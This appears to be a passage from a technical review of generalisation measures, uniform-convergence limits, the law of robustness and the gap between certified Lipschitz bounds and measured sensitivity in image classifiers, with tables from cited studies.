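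A vacuous bound could still rank networks correctly by generalisation gap. To test this, Jiang and colleagues varied seven training choices, including depth, width, dropout and learning rate, with three settings each. They trained the resulting 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10 to nearly the same training loss, and repetitions and a second dataset brought the total to over 10,000. For each of more than 40 measures they computed Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure ranks the networks perfectly and −1 if it ranks them in reverse. They also computed Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages over the seven choices. A measure that merely tracks one setting, such as depth, can less easily get a high Ψ than a high τ.

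| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral margin bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Inverse margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus random noise of 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The path norm combines products of weights along every path through the network. Sharpness measures how easily a change in the weights raises the training error.

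The spectral bound correlated negatively with the generalisation gap for all seven choices. The correlation was strongest for depth (−0.908), because deeper networks had larger bounds but smaller gaps. It was −0.762 for dropout, which usually reduces the gap but here increased the norms. Jiang and colleagues also measured how informative each measure is about the gap, regardless of direction. The spectral bound scored highest among the norm-based measures, mostly because it reflects depth.

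These results do not contradict the theorem, since the true error can fall while an upper bound on it rises. They are also compatible with the results for random labels, because changing the labels changes the difficulty of the task, and Jiang and colleagues kept the task fixed. They consider random labels a misleading test because such labels alter the dataset artificially.

Averages can also hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures in 1.6 million ranking comparisons and found that every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting. *Position* (2025) uses three architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST to argue that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile. Stability alone would not be enough, however, since the number of parameters does not change during training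 but is a poor way to rank networks.

### A limit on uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter found that these bounds can grow with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST with a batch size of one until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. With n training examples, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. The spectral margin bound and a related bound by Neyshabur and co-authors grew at least like n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data divides the test error by 3.3 and multiplies the bounds by at least 6.6. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

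One possible response is to apply uniform convergence to a smaller class. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that this can fail even if the class contains only classifiers that the training algorithm produces, all of which have almost no test error.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates, equal to 2yu, where y is the label (1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. It also has D coordinates of Gaussian noise, whose total squared length is about 32. Starting from zero weights, one gradient step with learning rate 1 sets the weights to the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the training set. If D = 1,024n, the classifier's score times the correct label is approximately as follows:

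| Input | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0, with standard deviation 1 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier gets about 99.997% of new examples right, but it gets every training example wrong if we reverse the noise in each one. The reversed dataset is as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small share of possible datasets, but it must exclude the same datasets for every classifier, so for some classifier both the training set and its reversed version remain. That classifier's error rate is 1 on the reversed set and almost 0 on the population, and any two-sided uniform convergence bound must cover this difference, so the bound must be close to 1 or larger.

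The usual norm bound for linear classifiers also fails here, because it does not shrink as n grows. The weight vector has length about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.66 and the training margin is about 36, so the bound, leaving out constants, is 6√n × 5.66/(36√n) ≈ 0.94 for every n. The example also shows that good generalisation does not imply robustness. The Lipschitz constant of the score is the weight vector's length, so a typical new example, with a score of magnitude 4, lies only 4/(6√n) from the decision boundary. With 10,000 training examples, this distance is about 0.007, compared with an input length of about 5.66.

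Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons, trained to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which produces another dataset from the same distribution. The network misclassified every point in this dataset, while its error on ordinary test data fell like 1/√n. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a simple boundary with small fluctuations around the training points, and that these fluctuations rarely affect new inputs.

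The theorem leaves open one-sided bounds, which limit only how far the population error exceeds the training error. Known techniques bound the difference in both directions, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayesian bounds also fail in their examples. They acknowledge that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. The result is consistent with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that learnability concerns every possible distribution, while the failure concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

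### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, combined the Lipschitz constant with the number of parameters. They showed that a model with too few parameters cannot fit noisy data closely and also have a small Lipschitz constant. Suppose that:

- The model has p adjustable parameters of at most polynomial size, and its output changes at a limited rate as they change.
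- The n training inputs are independent draws from a d-dimensional distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions.
- The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise, so their average variance for a given input, σ², is positive.
- The model's average squared training error is at most σ² − ε, which is possible only if it fits some of the noise.

With high probability, every such model then has a Lipschitz constant of at least order (ε/σ)√(nd/p), up to logarithms.

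Isoperimetry means that a Lipschitz function is nearly constant on most of the distribution. If a function of d-dimensional inputs has Lipschitz constant L, the probability that its output differs from its average by at least t is at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a fixed number. Gaussian inputs scaled to length about 1 satisfy this condition with c = 1. For these inputs, with d = 784 and L = 1, the outputs typically vary by at most about 1/√784 ≈ 0.036.

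Fitting noise is therefore hard for a smooth function. Suppose the labels are random, each 1 or −1. For at least one of these two values, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L matches the label with probability at most of order e^(−d/L²), so it matches a balanced set of n labels with probability at most of order e^(−nd/L²). A model with p bounded parameters behaves like a collection of about e^p functions, ignoring logarithms. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

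With 60,000 inputs in 784 dimensions, nd is about 47 million. Ignoring ε/σ and logarithms, the formula gives the following constants:

| Parameters | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 1 million | 6.9 |
| 47 million | 1 |

The rate is close to the best possible. A sum of smooth bumps, one at each training point, has n(d + 1) parameters and, for typical high-dimensional points, fits any labels with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d. With a smaller number of parameters p, projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions before placing the bumps gives a constant of order √(nd/p).

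The same argument gives a generalisation bound. For a class with p parameters and Lipschitz constant L, the main part of the Rademacher complexity is of order L√(p/(nd)), ignoring logarithms. This term falls as 1/√n, rather than at the n^(−1/d) rate for all L-Lipschitz functions, because the class is much smaller. It also falls as the dimension d grows, because isoperimetry makes each function more nearly constant.

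For a neural network, the logarithm in the law depends on how quickly the output can change with the weights. Bubeck and Sellke control this rate through the product bound. If that product grows at most polynomially, depth has almost no effect on the result. Without this condition, the lower bound also shrinks with the square root of the depth.

The limit on parameter size is necessary because a single real number with enough digits can encode an arbitrary function. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network in which one very large parameter selects a function that fits most of the random labels. The isoperimetry assumption is easier to relax, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to distributions without it. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers log-concave inputs, uneven mixtures, models with several outputs, and data from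 a Markov chain, where successive examples depend on each other.

### Applying the law to real data

Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison with real data highly speculative. Madry and co-authors trained MNIST networks of different sizes against adversarial attacks. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. To compare this with nd, Bubeck and Sellke replace the 784 pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives 1 to 10 million parameters. This estimate is closer to the observed range than the classical estimate of one parameter per training example.

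For ImageNet, they take n = 14 million and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. Under the law, a robust network then needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They suggest that robust ImageNet models might not have existed yet because networks were too small.

This prediction depends heavily on the effective dimension. One study that Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates it at about 40 for ImageNet, which gives only 14 million × 40 = 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. They warn that such estimates may not be appropriate for the law, because data on a smaller surface behave as if they had more dimensions. The number of examples is also uncertain, since researchers usually train robust classifiers on a subset of about 1.28 million images.

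The noise level is another difficulty because MNIST labels are almost always correct. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively treat the error rate of good models, about 2%, as σ². MNIST is then far too small to meet the theorem's explicit conditions. The version in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* requires nε² ≥ 4,096 ln(16/δ), with ε at most σ². Even with the largest allowed ε, 0.02, and a 1% chance of failure (δ = 0.01), n must be at least 75 million, compared with MNIST's 60,000.

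The constants are also far from those in the table above. The same version guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at least

(ε/512) · √(nd/(cQ)), where Q is at least p ln(48WJ/ε).

Here W limits the size of the parameters, and J limits how fast the output changes with them. With d = 784, p = n, ε = 0.1, c = 1 and WJ = 1, the guaranteed constant is about 0.002, while √(nd/p) is 28. The law describes how the required constant scales but does not give a usable number for a particular network.

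Madry and co-authors also measured a different quantity, accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks on new images, whereas the law relates training error to the Euclidean Lipschitz constant. The law does not show that training will find a smooth solution, so a model can have enough parameters and still not be robust. A small model can also avoid the trade-off by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point to experiments by Rice and co-authors in which stopping training early improved robustness, which is consistent with this explanation.

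## How far certified bounds lie from measured sensitivity

Certified Lipschitz bounds usually lie well above the slopes that researchers measure in the same networks. The ratio ranges from about 3 for a toy classifier with two inputs to about 10⁴⁰ for a 50-layer image classifier. Some of this gap comes from loose proofs, which a better method could tighten. The rest exists because a network is more sensitive at its worst inputs than at ordinary ones.

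### Splitting the gap into steps

The table lists five quantities, from a certified bound down to an actual attack, for the earlier two-neuron function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) + 3 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1). Distances are in the ℓ∞ norm. In this example, every real input lies within 0.25 of (1, 1), and the attacker changes only the first coordinate, by at most 0.25.

| Quantity | Value | Why it can exceed the next one |
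|---|---|---|
| Certified bound (here the product bound) | 8 | The proof allows combinations of slopes that no input produces |
| Global Lipschitz constant | 6 | The steepest inputs may look nothing like real data |
| Largest local constant near real data | 2 | A few real inputs may be far more sensitive than the rest |
| Typical gradient norm at a test input | 2 | The attack may miss the steepest direction |
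| Output change per unit of distance under attack | 1 | |

A better proof could lower the certified bound from 8 to 6 but no further, because the function has slope 6 at some inputs. Near the data the slope is 2, so a certificate that covers only small balls around the data can give a bound below 6. The attack measured 1 instead of 2 because it was weak, since raising both coordinates together changes the output by 2 per unit.

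If an attack starts where the network is flat and moves into a steeper region, the change in output per unit of input distance can exceed the gradient norm at the starting point.

For a large network, nobody knows the global Lipschitz constant or the largest local constant near the data. Researchers can compute an upper bound on both, and gradient norms that are lower bounds on both. When the upper and lower bounds are far apart, researchers cannot tell from the gap alone how much of it comes from a loose upper bound.

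### Product bounds against gradient norms

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants of networks trained without any control of that constant. The upper bound is the product bound, and the lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm at any training input.

In a toy example, a ReLU network learned to separate three overlapping classes in a square with sides of length 10. The product bound was 389.1, and the largest norm at a training point was 135.8. A million points spread over the square, typically about 0.01 apart, gave a largest norm of 144.2. Because these points are so dense, 144.2 is probably close to the true constant on the square. If so, the product bound is about 2.7 times too large, while the estimate from the training points is only 6% too low. That estimate is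 close because the network is steepest near its decision boundaries, which run between the training points.

The gap is far wider for ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet. Khromov and Singh computed gradient norms at 200,000 images, because covering all 1.2 million would have taken almost as much computation as training the network. The product bound exceeded the largest norm by up to about 40 orders of magnitude. The bound was already about 10²⁷ before training began. It is not strictly certified, since they used power iteration for the layer norms and gave every pooling layer a constant of 1, but those errors are negligible compared with this gap.

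The sample might have missed inputs with larger gradient norms, so the researchers searched for them. For ResNet18, a smaller network of the same kind, they took the 1,000 images with the highest gradient norms and formed a million weighted averages of them. The norms rose by less than a factor of 2. In other experiments, adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images and inputs from outside the training distribution raised the largest norm only slightly.

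Khromov and Singh conclude that gradient norms describe the network's behaviour around the data much better than the product bound does. The evidence supports this for inputs that resemble the data, but it does not establish how large the global Lipschitz constant is. Averages of real images fill a tiny part of the input space. Even among those averages, a million random draws show only, with 99% confidence, that at most about 5 in a million have a gradient norm larger than the largest found.

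### Random networks

For randomly initialised networks, theorems give both upper and lower bounds on the true Lipschitz constant. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) studies fully connected ReLU networks with d inputs, one output and L hidden layers of N neurons each. The weights follow normal distributions scaled so that each hidden layer preserves the squared length of its input on average.

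With one hidden layer, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is of order √d with high probability, whatever the biases. For deeper networks that are wide enough and have symmetrically distributed biases, it is at least √d/4. The upper bound is of order

(3√2)^L · √(ln(eN/(d + 1))) · √d.

At a fixed depth, the two bounds differ by a factor that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the width. But this factor grows exponentially with depth. For L = 10 hidden layers, (3√2)^L is about 1.9 million.

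Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, removed the exponential factor. For very wide networks without biases, they proved upper and lower bounds of order √(d · ln(eL)) on the Euclidean constant. With biases from a fixed symmetric distribution such as the normal, their upper bound is of order √d(√L + √(ln N)), still far from exponential in the depth.

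A large random N-by-N matrix with this scaling has a spectral norm of about 2√2, so each extra layer multiplies the product bound by about 2.8. Going from 10 to 20 hidden layers multiplies the bound by about 33,000. The same change multiplies √(ln(eL)) by 1.1, so almost all of the product bound's growth with depth comes from slack in the proof.

Such a network is also not much steeper at its worst input than at an ordinary one. Dirksen and colleagues showed that the gradient norm at a single fixed input is of order √d. With L hidden layers, the global Lipschitz constant is larger by a factor of order √(ln(eL)), which is about 1.8 for ten layers, ignoring fixed constants.

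These theorems suggest that most of the 10²⁷ bound for ResNet50 at initialization is looseness, but they do not prove it, because they cover only fully connected networks. The sharp result also requires a width of order dL⁶ · ln(eL), which is more than two billion neurons per layer for 784 inputs and ten hidden layers.

### How training and width change the gap

Training takes a network far from its random starting point. Khromov and Singh followed two ReLU networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a dataset of 40-number signals modelled on MNIST. Between initialisation and convergence, the two measures grew by these factors:

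| Width | Largest gradient norm | Product bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63 | 66 |
| 65,536 | 40 | 10 |

The difference between the two measures grew rapidly, but certified radii depend on their ratio, which rose by only about 5% in the narrow network and fell to a quarter of its initial value in the wide one.

For trained networks with more layers, the best evidence of how loose the bounds are comes from networks with so few inputs that a grid of points can cover the input space. In Scaman and Virmaux's two-input networks, the product bound was 5 times the steepest slope found on the grid for four layers and about 1,100 times for ten. Depth therefore loosens the bound in trained networks too, at least in small ones.

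Width has a less regular effect. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. The product bound, the largest gradient norm and the average gradient norm all rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, then fell. The test loss followed the same pattern, which researchers call double descent.

Noisy labels can raise or lower the measured slope. On CIFAR-10, shuffling more of the labels raised the largest gradient norm while the network could still fit them, and lowered it once the network could not. A network that cannot fit random labels does best by predicting nearly the same thing everywhere, which requires little slope. Very wide networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones. The gap between certified bound and measured sensitivity on one network therefore does not reliably predict the gap on another, even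 if they share an architecture.

### Slopes between pairs of images

Bose (2022), in *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks*, compared certified bounds with slopes between pairs of test images. The fully connected MNIST network classified 96.9% of test images correctly, and the convolutional CIFAR-10 network 54%. Bose reports two sets of figures for each dataset:

| Dataset | Product bound | LipSDP bound | Largest slope between images |
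|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first set | 2,041.6 | 800.5 | 18.91 |
| MNIST, second set | 997.5 | 406.7 | 27.93 |
| CIFAR-10, first set | 733.2 | not computed | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10, second set | 727.1 | not computed | 19.28 |

Bose concludes that even the tighter bounds are 20 to 50 times larger than the actual Lipschitz constant. In the MNIST figures, the bounds are 42 and 15 times the largest observed slope, but that slope can be far below the constant. Bose also does not say which variant of LipSDP produced the bounds, and bounds from LipSDP-Network would not be valid.

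Slopes between distant images understate sensitivity because they average over the points between the images and measure change in only one direction. Let u be the unit vector pointing from image x to image y. The slope between them is the length of the average of J(z)u over the points z on the segment from x to y.

The first reason is that the slope between two images is an average along the segment joining them, so a short steep stretch can have little effect on it. The earlier score, which rises from −1 to 1 across a zone 0.1 wide and is constant on either side, has a Lipschitz constant of 20, but the slope between two images 10 apart on opposite sides of the zone is only 2/10 = 0.2. Changes along the segment can also cancel, so the slope may be 0 if the score rises and falls again between the two images.

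The second reason is that the Jacobian norm measures sensitivity in the steepest direction, and the line from one digit to another rarely points that way.

Khromov and Singh compared the two estimates on one of their MNIST1D networks. At the end of training, the largest Jacobian norm was 19.39, more than twice the largest slope between training inputs, which was 8.84. There is no reason to expect the same ratio on MNIST, whose inputs have 784 dimensions instead of 40, so Bose's slopes cannot be corrected by doubling them.

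Bose also found that the estimates levelled off. The average of the largest slopes rose from 15.24 in sets of 50 MNIST images to 27.59 in sets of 5,000, close to the overall maximum of 27.93. The test set has only 10,000 images, so as the sets grow, the estimates must approach the largest slope between any two of those images, however steep the network is between them. Bose interprets the levelling off as convergence to the actual constant, but it would happen even if the actual constant were much larger.

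### When the multiplied weights give a lower bound

Fazlyab and colleagues computed a lower bound on the global constant without sampling, using the norm of the product of the weight matrices, ‖W_K ⋯ W₁‖. Their LipSDP upper bounds nearly matched it on MNIST networks.

For a ReLU network, this norm can exceed the true constant. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Both layers have weights 1 and −1, so the product of the weight matrices is 1 + 1 = 2. This supposed lower bound is twice the true constant because the two neurons are never active for the same input.

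The norm of the matrix product is a valid lower bound if some input switches every neuron on, because the network is linear around that input and its Jacobian is exactly that product. When all earlier neurons are on, the input to each neuron is a linear function of x plus a constant, so every neuron is on when x strictly satisfies a set of linear inequalities. A linear program can determine whether such an x exists.

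With one hidden layer, such an input exists if the rows of W₁ are linearly independent, since W₁x can then take any value. With a second hidden layer, it may not exist, because that layer's neurons receive only non-negative numbers, and a neuron with negative weights and no positive bias never switches on. In a tanh network without biases, the norm is always valid because every neuron has slope 1 at x = 0.

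Fazlyab and colleagues do not report such a check. If their networks passed it, the true constant would lie between two nearly equal numbers, so the certified upper bound would be nearly tight. But the input that switches every neuron on might look nothing like a digit, so the result would still not describe the network's sensitivity near real images.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

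For classifiers, the gap also appears as the difference between certified robust accuracy and accuracy under attack. As *LiST* (2026) points out, the true robust accuracy lies between them. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound because an attack may fail where a better one would succeed.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack give lower and upper bounds on a network's true robust accuracy only if both refer to the same set of input changes. For a large BRONet on CIFAR-10, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports 70.6% certified robust accuracy and 68.8% accuracy under attack. The certified figure can be higher because the certificate covers Euclidean changes of up to 36/255 (about 0.141), while the attack can change every pixel value by up to 2/255, a Euclidean distance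 of up to 0.435.

A Euclidean certificate needs a radius of 0.435 to cover that attack, just above 108/255. BRONet's certified robust accuracy at 108/255 is 42.5%, so its Lipschitz bound guarantees at most 42.5% accuracy against changes of 2/255 per value. The table compares this with other networks on CIFAR-10, in percentages. STAPS, SABR and IBP train networks with interval bounds or variants of them, and their certificates apply directly to the ℓ∞ norm. TRADES is a form of adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs. The TRADES figures come from *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026).

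| Network | Change per value | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAPS | 2/255 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 62.7 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.5 | 65.8 | 62.6 |
| BRONet | 2/255 | 81.6 | 68.8 | at most 42.5 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.9 | 35.4 | 35.3 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0 | 35.7 | 35.3 |
| BRONet | 8/255 | 81.6 | 21.0 | not reported |
| TRADES | about 8/255 | 84.9 | 56.6 | none |

At 2/255, BRONet is more accurate under attack than STAPS and SABR, but its certified accuracy is at least 20 points lower than theirs. It is also at least 26 points below BRONet's own accuracy under attack. Much of that second gap may come from converting between norms, because the Euclidean certificate must also cover changes concentrated in a few pixels, which the attack is not allowed to make.

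A comparison in the Euclidean norm at one radius would avoid the conversion, but such comparisons are still patchy. Menon and colleagues tested their network with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at the usual radius of 36/255. They found that very few earlier papers had reported AutoAttack results on TinyImageNet.

The gap also depends on the radius. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) tested 1-Lipschitz networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. Using the most damaging of three attacks on each image, it found that the gap between certified and attacked accuracy widened as the radius grew. The paper gives three reasons. First, the bounds are tight only for small changes, since large radii call for networks that are more robust but less accurate. Second, the certificate allows for output changes that become harder to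 achieve as the radius grows. Third, the attacks may miss the worst case.

The networks with the best results under attack are adversarially trained and have no certificates. Brau and colleagues give the highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 as 74%, for a network trained on 300 million generated images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Nobody has proved how much of that accuracy would remain under a better attack. Adversarial training searches only approximately for the worst change to each input, so the network learns to resist the attacks that the search finds.

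Adversarial training lowers certified bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues found smaller LipSDP bounds for adversarially trained MNIST networks than for ordinary ones. Training a network to have a smaller bound also seems to make it more robust. Newhouse and colleagues, in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), attacked two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks that both had a clean accuracy of about 45%. The one trained to have a smaller Lipschitz bound lost accuracy more gradually as the attack grew. Xu and Sivaranjani compared two MNIST classifiers under Euclidean attacks of size 1/256 to 1/2 and report that the classifiers' certified local bounds matched the pattern of failures. The last two comparisons each involve only two networks, so they show that small bounds and robustness can occur together but not how reliably one predicts the other.

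### Whether the cost moves into clean accuracy

Training for certificates can almost close the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. For the IBP network, the gap is at most 0.1 percentage points under changes of 8/255. But this network makes many more mistakes than the TRADES network. Its clean accuracy is only 48.9%, which is lower than the TRADES network's accuracy under attack.

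Lipschitz networks show a similar trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, and changing the training loss can alter it even when the architecture stays the same. Brau and colleagues note that a higher softmax temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy further.

How a Lipschitz penalty affects accuracy depends on the task. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* compares networks with and without the penalty, using three types of final layer. On MNIST, two of the penalised networks were slightly more accurate than their unpenalised counterparts, but on CIFAR-10 the unpenalised networks were more accurate.

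Yang and co-authors argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that this trade-off is not inevitable for image data. They call a distribution r-separated if inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. In four image datasets, they found r was much larger than the changes attackers usually make.

For such data, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust. Give each class the score

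−(distance from x to the nearest possible input of that class) / r

and predict the class with the highest score. An input of class c has score 0 for c and at most −2 for every other class. A change shorter than r moves each score by less than 1. The score for c stays above −1 and the others stay below it, so the prediction cannot change.

Yang and co-authors describe this as a result about local smoothness, but it also holds globally. The distance to a fixed set has Lipschitz constant at most 1 everywhere, so each score has a global constant of at most 1/r. A small global constant is therefore compatible with perfect accuracy on separated data.

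However, the construction requires every possible input of each class, while a training algorithm has only a sample. The measured distances also come from finite datasets, so new images of different classes could be closer together.

Prach and Lampert prove in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) that a robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn from the available data. In their theorem, each input contains two clues to its label. The sign of one coordinate is the label, which a linear classifier can learn easily, but an attacker can flip that sign. The signs of the other coordinates also determine the label, through an unknown rule. Changes smaller than 1 cannot flip these signs, so a classifier that applies the rule is perfectly robust to such changes.

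Training examples show the rule only for the sign combinations they contain, and 30 such coordinates have more than a billion combinations. By the theorem, any learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51% over this family of tasks, although each task has a perfect robust classifier.

Real images may be easier than this, since they have more structure than an arbitrary rule. But the theorem shows why separation alone does not predict the loss in accuracy. The gains from generated images suggest that limited data account for some of that loss in current Lipschitz networks, though they do not show that more data would eliminate it.

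### Is the global constant the wrong measure?

These measurements may be a sign that global constants are the wrong measure of sensitivity. The clearest example is a vision transformer with standard attention, which has no finite global constant, although Khromov and Singh measured its gradient norms at 50,000 ImageNet images. Those norms show how the network responds to small changes in photographs, whereas the constant is infinite because of inputs far from any photograph.

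This reading is largely right for networks trained without Lipschitz control, where a local bound is the better tool if there is enough compute to calculate it. But the global constant can be informative, as Yang and co-authors' construction shows, and training can keep it small. A network with a known small constant can certify any input in one run, whereas a local bound needs a separate calculation for every input.

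A tighter proof would not make an ordinary network robust. On Brau and colleagues' example image, the 56-layer residual network's margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The network really is this sensitive, so no valid certificate for that image could exceed that distance, even with an exact Lipschitz constant.

Low measured sensitivity is weak evidence of safety. Gradient norms measured at test images don't bound the gradient at the points in between, and an attacker can choose those points. Failed attacks are also weak evidence. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which researchers show that a new defence withstands known attacks, and stronger or better-tuned attacks later weaken it.

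For a particular input, a local certified bound and a strong attack together give lower and upper limits on the distance to the decision boundary. If the certificate guarantees a radius of 0.20 and an attack succeeds at 0.25, the certified radius is at most 0.05 below the true distance. If the attack succeeds only at 2, the input might be far safer than the certificate guarantees, or the attack might have missed a closer adversarial example. Finding out which requires a tighter bound or a stronger attack.
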